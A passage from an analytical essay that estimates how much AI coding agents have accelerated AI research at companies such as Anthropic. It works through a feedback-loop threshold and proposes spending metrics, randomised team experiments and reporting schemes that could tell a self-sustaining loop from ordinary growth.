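AI's share of the whole acceleration also depends on labour's weight, and would be 72% if that weight were 0.9 instead of 0.55, even with a constant price. Tadepalli objects that companies spend on each input roughly in proportion to its contribution, and that by Epoch AI's estimates they spend less on staff than on research compute. That would put labour's weight below one half. The objection is reasonable, but coding agents do researchers' work and also run on chips. If their cost counts as labour, as it arguably should, labour's weight is higher.

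Tadepalli says the result does not depend on Greenblatt's exact equation. With a constant price, this is true in one sense, because labour and compute grow by the same factor. Their ratio and their contributions to each further gain therefore stay the same, however easily one can replace the other.

The answer changes if we assume that experiment compute had not grown. The pace of research rises fourfold when labour and experiment compute both rise fourfold, but only 1.7- to 2.5-fold when labour alone does, for elasticities of substitution between 0.5 and 2.58. AI alone would then account for between 31% and 52% of the acceleration.

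### Compute that a company adds because of AI

METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% partly apply to different questions. If the question is how fast Anthropic would be progressing if it had never had coding agents, METR's figure is closer, because without agents the company would have had less reason to expand its experiments and would not have used the extra compute. Tadepalli's figure is closer if the question is how much the agents contribute with a given number of chips.

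A confounder is another cause that changes along with tool use and could produce the same speed-up. Compute that Anthropic would have bought anyway, because investors were generous or customers were waiting, is a confounder. But if Anthropic added compute because AI had made experiments more worthwhile, that compute is a mediator, a step through which AI affects speed. Removing a mediator's effect leaves part of AI's contribution out of the estimate.

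The extra compute still doesn't count towards an onset, for the same reason that chips bought with AI revenue don't. The distinction matters in practice once the supply of chips stops growing. A company can respond to its first productive agents by moving chips from customers to researchers, but only until it has no more to move. After that, better agents bring only the labour part of the gain. A government cap on research compute would have the same effect, and Tadepalli argues that his result favours such caps.

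Both figures imply that AI has raised the pace. If progress has doubled, AI added 0.8 to the old pace of 1 by METR's share, or 0.44 by Tadepalli's. If progress is only 1.4 times the old pace, the lower estimate, AI added about 0.18 by Tadepalli's share. An effect that small would be hard to distinguish from errors in the index.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra runs the calculation in the opposite direction. She assumes that AI has roughly doubled the pace of overall progress and asks how much faster it must have made the researchers:

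1. Researchers improve algorithms, but capabilities also grow because companies use more training compute. If algorithms account for two-thirds of normal progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. If they account for half, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
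3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute was enough to offset this. At the new pace it no longer is, so the uplift has to keep rising just to maintain that pace. After several months, Cotra guesses, it must have reached about ten.

Like Greenblatt, she means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, not that there are ten times as many of them.

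We can work out the last step with the research equation. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year and has now been improving 2.5 times as fast for three months. It is then about 1.5 times as high as it would otherwise have been. The labour uplift needed at the start was 2.5², or 6.25. If the returns to research effort, $r$, are 2, the uplift must since have risen 1.5-fold, to about 9. If $r$ is 1, it must have risen 2.3-fold, to about 14.

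Over a whole year, the uplift would have to reach about 32 with $r$ at 2, and about 170 with $r$ at 1. Nobody at Anthropic reports an uplift that large. This suggests that either METR is right that AI was not the main cause of the acceleration at first, or other inputs, such as experiment compute, have also grown faster than before.

Cotra says her figure agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. In March, the median answer in Anthropic's poll was four times. This agreement does not strongly support her figure, because people in earlier trials misjudged their own gains. Cotra also calls her estimate very uncertain. A doubling surprised some people who had used similar models. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

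In the second step of her calculation, Cotra squares the required speed-up because she assumes that experiment compute did not respond to AI, whereas Tadepalli assumes that it grew in proportion to researchers' productivity. On Tadepalli's assumption, making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast takes only two to three times the labour, so anyone who accepts Tadepalli's 44% should also accept an uplift much smaller than ten. Experiment compute probably grew in response to AI, but by less than productivity did, so the uplift probably lies between the two answers.

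### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cotra warns that such gains could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Whether they would compound without more staff and chips depends on the loop condition. In September 2026, before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how far AI was from meeting that condition. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and asked how much each additional point raises the productivity of AI research.

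The required amount follows from the research equation. Let $s$ be the number of index points that models gain when the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by one, which means that efficiency rises 2.7-fold. Let $u$ be the proportional gain in research effort from each index point. Better algorithms then raise research effort by $us$, and the research equation weighs this gain against the growing difficulty of further improvements. The growth rate rises only if

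$$u > \frac{1}{r\,s}$$

The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues corresponds to an $rs$ of 6.5, so the threshold is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per index point.

For the actual gain, they took a reported fourfold increase in the productivity of AI engineers since the launch of coding agents, during which the index rose by 16 points:

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

That is about 9% per point, too little for self-sustaining acceleration. Engineers would have had to become about 12 times as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and add that the return appears to have been rising.

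The later figures reported by Anthropic's staff don't clearly change the result. Suppose the fourfold gain describes March 2026 and the 12-fold gain describes October, seven months later. In that time, models would have gained about 9 points at the public index's pace of about 15 points a year, or about 17 at AECI's pace of 29, if the two scales are comparable.

| Reported uplift | Points since the launch of coding agents | Gain per point | Uplift needed to reach the threshold |
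|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 16 | 9% | 12× |
| 12×, public index's pace | 25 | 10% | 47× |
| 12×, AECI's pace | 33 | 8% | 160× |

A stronger loop requires more uplift *per point*, and the points have been rising too, so a higher uplift alone is not enough. Even counting only the months since March, the return is between about 6% and 13%. Using Cotra's tenfold estimate instead would give slightly lower figures and would be circular, since she derived it from the acceleration.

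Two other corrections could matter more. First, the calculation treats engineers' productivity as the whole of research effort. If experiment compute is fixed, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only 2.1-fold under Greenblatt's weights, which cuts the return from 9% to about 5% per point. The second correction could work in the other direction, because the threshold is sensitive to $r$, for which earlier studies of software found very wide ranges. If $r$ were twice as high as the calibration implies, the threshold would fall to about 8%, below the original estimate of 9%. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, which could narrow the range for $r$, but those estimates are redacted.

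A loop below the threshold could nevertheless account for a doubled pace. At 9% per point it has 56% of the strength that it needs to sustain itself. As long as staff and compute keep growing at their old rates, such a loop eventually raises the growth of algorithmic efficiency by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-0.56} \approx 2.3$$

If algorithms account for two-thirds of overall progress, overall progress speeds up about 1.9-fold. This equals METR's main estimate, but the figures used here are so uncertain that the match could easily be luck. If the outside inputs stopped growing, the same loop would slow the decline in progress but could not prevent it.

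## Measurements that could separate a loop from ordinary growth

Nobody outside the AI companies knows some of the most important numbers in these calculations, such as how much of their research budgets they spend on AI agents, but the companies could measure most of them. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers proposed what to measure and which experiments to run. To be useful, a measurement has to rule out at least one ordinary cause of faster progress, such as a bigger budget, larger training runs or a one-time gain from a good tool.

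### Spending, chips and staff

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Several concern human oversight and misbehaviour by AI systems, but others are directly relevant to acceleration.

The simplest of these is the capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes to computing. If AI agents take over researchers' work, money should move from salaries to chips. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research staff and $2 billion on compute, a capital share of 67%. Spending another $500 million on compute for coding agents raises the share to 71%, but so does spending it on a larger training run, and higher chip prices would have a similar effect.

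A breakdown of compute use would rule out a larger training run as the explanation for faster progress. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report separately how much compute goes to training, experiments, internal AI agents, and customers. Compute use by internal agents and customers should grow at roughly the same rate if a company is merely growing, but the agents' use should grow faster than customers' use if AI is taking over research.

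| Measurement | If AI is speeding up research | If the company is only growing | Other possible causes of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute's share of research spending | Rises | Stays level or rises | Larger training runs, chip prices |
| Compute for internal agents, relative to customers | Rises | Roughly level | Weak demand from customers |
| Number of researchers | Rises or falls | Rises | Funding, the job market, a new strategy |
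| Yearly gain in compute efficiency | Rises by more than staff and experiment compute explain | Rises only if those inputs grow faster | Methods that work best at large scale, better data |

Headcount is hard to interpret because AI can make researchers more valuable before it replaces them, so a company might hire more people early in a loop.

Only the last row measures the pace of progress. The others measure automation, which can advance a long way without speeding up progress much if one essential step still needs people. A small increase in automation can also speed up progress a lot. If AI does 95% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 20 times as fast. At 99% it goes 100 times as fast, so automating four more percentage points of the work makes research five times as fast as it was at 95%.

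### Why a share of spending can stand in for an elasticity

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for three kinds of data: how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown since 2024, how many technical advances AI has produced, and how the companies divide research spending among people, experiment compute and AI inference (running AI models to do research).

They want the spending shares because they can use them to estimate elasticities without an experiment. A company that spends well shifts money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each brings the same gain. In the example above, 1% more staff costs $10 million and 1% more compute costs $20 million. If every extra dollar is equally useful, the extra compute brings twice the gain. With constant returns to scale, the elasticities add up to one, so they must be one-third for staff and two-thirds for compute, the same as the shares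 of spending.

The growth of total research effort is then an average of the growth of each input, weighted by spending:

$$g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K$$

The $S$ terms are the shares of spending on people ($L$), experiment compute ($E$) and AI inference ($K$), and the $g$ terms are the logarithmic growth rates of these inputs. Dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by $g_R$ gives $r$, the returns to research effort.

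Suppose in one year a company increases its research staff by half, triples its experiment compute and uses ten times as much AI inference, while algorithmic efficiency triples. If the spending shares average 20%, 60% and 20%, $r$ is about 0.9. An analyst who didn't know about the inference would get about 1.2. The missing figure would therefore move the estimate across the critical value, and Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on it.

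This division is valid only while the growth rate of efficiency is roughly constant. That rate changes when a loop begins, so the method works best on data from before then.

The inference share can also be used to check reported productivity gains. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index equals $\gamma S_K$, where $S_K$ is inference's share of research spending and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the proportional increase in inference compute that would be as useful as the extra point. Older studies imply a $\gamma$ of 0.15 to 0.3. The reported fourfold gain among Anthropic's engineers is about 9% per point, which would require an inference share of 29% to 58%. But Cunningham and colleagues assume that the share is still small. Either the engineers overestimate their gains, $\gamma$ is out of date, or the company gets far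 more from its agents than it pays for them. Publishing the inference share would help show which explanation is right.

Cost shares can mislead when a company can't buy as much as it wants. If chips are scarce, an extra chip may be worth far more to the company than its market price, and compute's share of spending then understates its importance. Shares can also mislead while a company is still adjusting its spending. OpenAI's managers could hardly have known whether the last dollar was well spent while the company's use of research compute for coding agents was growing 100-fold in six months. Even a careful budget shows only what managers believe each input is worth. Cost shares also measure the effect of a 1% change, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if AI supplied ten times as much labour.

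### Training compute and AI's share of the advances

Many leading AI companies stopped disclosing their training compute in 2024, so outsiders can't easily tell whether progress came from better methods or bigger training runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that estimates of $r$ have the same problem.

Testing new methods at several model sizes would help separate a loop from ordinary growth. If a year's new methods cut training compute to a third in both small and large models, the gain didn't come from growth in compute.

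Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, suggest asking for what fraction of improvements an AI system would deserve to be first author. That fraction wouldn't show how much AI sped up progress, because people might have found the same improvements a month later. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of one AI research agent, identifies the missing comparison as a human researcher with the same problem, the same compute and the same number of ideas to test. Between the study's first two phases, the agent also gained access to published research, permission to edit code and new instructions that encouraged novel ideas, so it is impossible to tell which of these changed its results.

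*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and expresses that skill as a multiplier on compute. Such a test could show that AI helps with more than writing code faster. But the tasks need just one graphics chip and usually take under ten minutes to score, whereas research on the largest models is slower and gives less certain feedback. *TasteVal* warns that its results may therefore overstate AI's taste.

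### Four groups of research teams

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have got most of what they can from historical data and now need experiments. They propose giving researchers random compute budgets and measuring how much each researcher achieves. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise the amount of labour too. Random assignment matters because companies probably give the most chips to their best people, which makes chips look more productive than they are.

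Labour's elasticity could determine whether software progress can speed itself up without more chips. Ho and Whitfill guess from spending shares that compute has an elasticity of about two-thirds, which leaves one-third for labour. Under the simplest assumptions, $r$ would then have to exceed 3 for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If labour's elasticity is 0.55, as in Greenblatt's model, $r$ needs to exceed only 1.8.

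A small version of the experiment could give many teams the same problem, such as cutting the compute needed to train a model to a set level. Each team would have three months. Two coin tosses would decide whether it got double the usual staff and double the usual compute. The table sets the average progress of teams with normal staff and compute at 1:

| Double labour | Double compute | Double both | Meaning |
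|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Compute is the bottleneck, and AI labour alone would not help |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Labour is the bottleneck, and AI could speed up research on existing chips |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Research needs both in fixed proportions |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | Each can partly replace the other |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Extra teams repeat each other's work, or the steps have to happen one after another |

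Doubling labour and compute is enough to reveal a strict bottleneck, but not to measure how well labour can replace compute. That depends on how the gains from doubling each one combine. If the elasticity of substitution is one, doubling both multiplies the separate gains. With Greenblatt's weights, the combined gain is 12% above that product if the elasticity is 0.5, and 7% below it if the elasticity is 2.58, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates. If about two-thirds of equally equipped teams finish within a factor of 1.65 of the typical result, it would take nearly 900 teams to distinguish 0.5 from 2.58 by the usual statistical standards.

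Multiplying the inputs by ten instead of two makes the difference far larger. The combined result would be three times the product of the separate effects in one case and less than half of it in the other, so about a dozen teams would be enough to tell them apart. Even so, small differences near an elasticity of one matter a great deal in the long run. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress only about 30-fold, while at exactly one there is no limit. But with equal weights, doubling labour raises progress by 40% at 0.83 and 41% at one.

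Giving a dozen teams ten times the human staff would be very expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead, which would also show directly what more agents add. It would avoid the problem in METR's trial, where people withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. The cheapest substitute is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but comparing them with the results of even a small experiment would show how far to trust them.

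Results from small models may not apply to large ones. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test. Small experiments could therefore make compute look less important than it is. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that only a few organisations could afford tests at full size. A three-month trial also can't show whether the next improvement will be harder to find.

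### Following a gain into the next model

Burtsev proposes measuring the loop itself over several generations of models. This requires four quantities:

- **Feedback strength** is how much a more capable model raises the productivity of later research. METR's pilot, which gave people either an older or a newer Claude model for the same task, measured something close to this.
- **Carry-over** is the fraction of the possible gain that reaches the next system. If agents find 100 equally valuable improvements in small tests and 25 end up in the next model, carry-over is 25%.
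- **Cycle time** is the delay before an improvement makes further research more productive.
- **Rising difficulty** is how quickly the same effort comes to yield less. A company could estimate it by keeping an old model unchanged and giving it the same compute each year to improve the latest training code.

Burtsev's ratio depends on feedback strength, carry-over and rising difficulty, and gains grow only if it exceeds one. Measuring the ratio would help rule out a bigger budget as the explanation, because more money does not change the ratio in the basic model. A one-time gain from a new tool would appear in one cycle but produce no further gains in the next.

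Cycle time limits how fast the gains can grow. With a ratio of 1.5, an extra gain takes at least ten months to double if the cycle is six months, and at least five months if the cycle is three, however much the company spends.

Measurements at a single company could miss a loop that runs through the whole industry. Suppose two companies each have an internal ratio of 0.7, so gains within either one would fade. If each also gets 0.4 from the other's published research, tools or former employees, the combined ratio would be 1.1 and gains would grow. Nobody has yet measured Burtsev's four quantities directly.

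*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers the simpler test of whether each system helps build a successor that needs less work for the next gain of similar size, or gets further on the same budget. This has to continue through a series of systems, so a one-time gain would not pass. But failing the test would not rule out the onset of a loop. Suppose each improvement takes 20% more work than the last, while AI lets the company do 50% more work per month. Improvements then arrive in 20% less time, even though each one takes more work.

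### Whether data would settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues doubt that better data will bring the two sides together. Their report describes a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of how research works. The report describes four:

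- AI automates more and more research, and the gains compound into an explosion.
- AI automates more and more research, but the results are too small to sustain further gains, and progress levels off.
- AI automates some steps, and the remaining human steps limit the speed.
- AI automates existing steps, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work.

People who expect fast AI progress and people who expect slow progress can both explain away evidence against their view. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, the first group blamed poor software around the models, while the second saw a basic weakness. When AI takes over more tasks, the first group sees the start of a feedback loop, while the second thinks that only the easy tasks have been automated.

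This is a strong argument about forecasts, but a weaker one about whether a loop has already sped up research. If doubling labour in the four-group experiment produced no extra progress, AI labour alone would not be speeding up that kind of research now. Someone who expects an explosion could still argue that future AI will find methods that need less compute.

The four pictures also differ in how researchers should spend their time. If a few human steps limit progress, those steps should take up a growing share of the working day. If research keeps needing new kinds of human work, the list of tasks should keep changing. People should have less and less to do in both the explosion and the levelling-off, but efficiency gains should keep growing only in the explosion. Chan and colleagues propose software that records how researchers divide their time. Combined with efficiency data, these records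 could distinguish all four pictures, though the differences may be clear only when automation is far advanced and so may give little early warning.

People do change their minds to some extent. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Their estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Mowshowitz writes that METR's assessment of Anthropic led many people to expect faster progress. But METR had access to private data and still could not settle how to interpret much of it, so better access will not be enough without experiments that separate the causes. It would also help if each side said beforehand which results would change its mind.

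### Who could check the figures

Most of these measurements would come from companies with reasons to skew them. Chan and colleagues worry that a company might understate automation to avoid government intervention. Toner and colleagues note that companies may also choose what to publish with investors in mind, which could lead them to overstate it.

The capital share is among the easiest figures to check, because companies already record research spending for tax purposes. The division of compute between experiments and work by AI agents is harder to check, because the company decides how to classify each job. An outside auditor would need to inspect samples of the jobs. Outsiders can roughly estimate staff numbers and compute from public sources, which would at least expose large errors.

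Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for some measurements than for others. Chan and colleagues rate the division of compute as highly sensitive because it could show competitors how productive a company's research is. METR's assessment showed that an outside group can examine such data, but the company may remove most of the useful evidence before publication. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. This would protect secrets but could hide the start of a loop at the leading company. For example, if AI inference is 40% of research spending at one company and 5% at each of four others of the same size, the industry figure is 12%.

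Toner and colleagues discuss a two-tier reporting system, with detailed reports to government and general ones to the public. They also suggest protecting employees who reveal what is happening inside their company, since most whistleblower laws cover only illegal conduct and an unreported acceleration may not break any law. Some workshop participants with government experience said companies were already willing to share information informally. Strict reporting rules could make companies more guarded by giving their lawyers more say, and could write into law a list of measurements that soon goes out of date.
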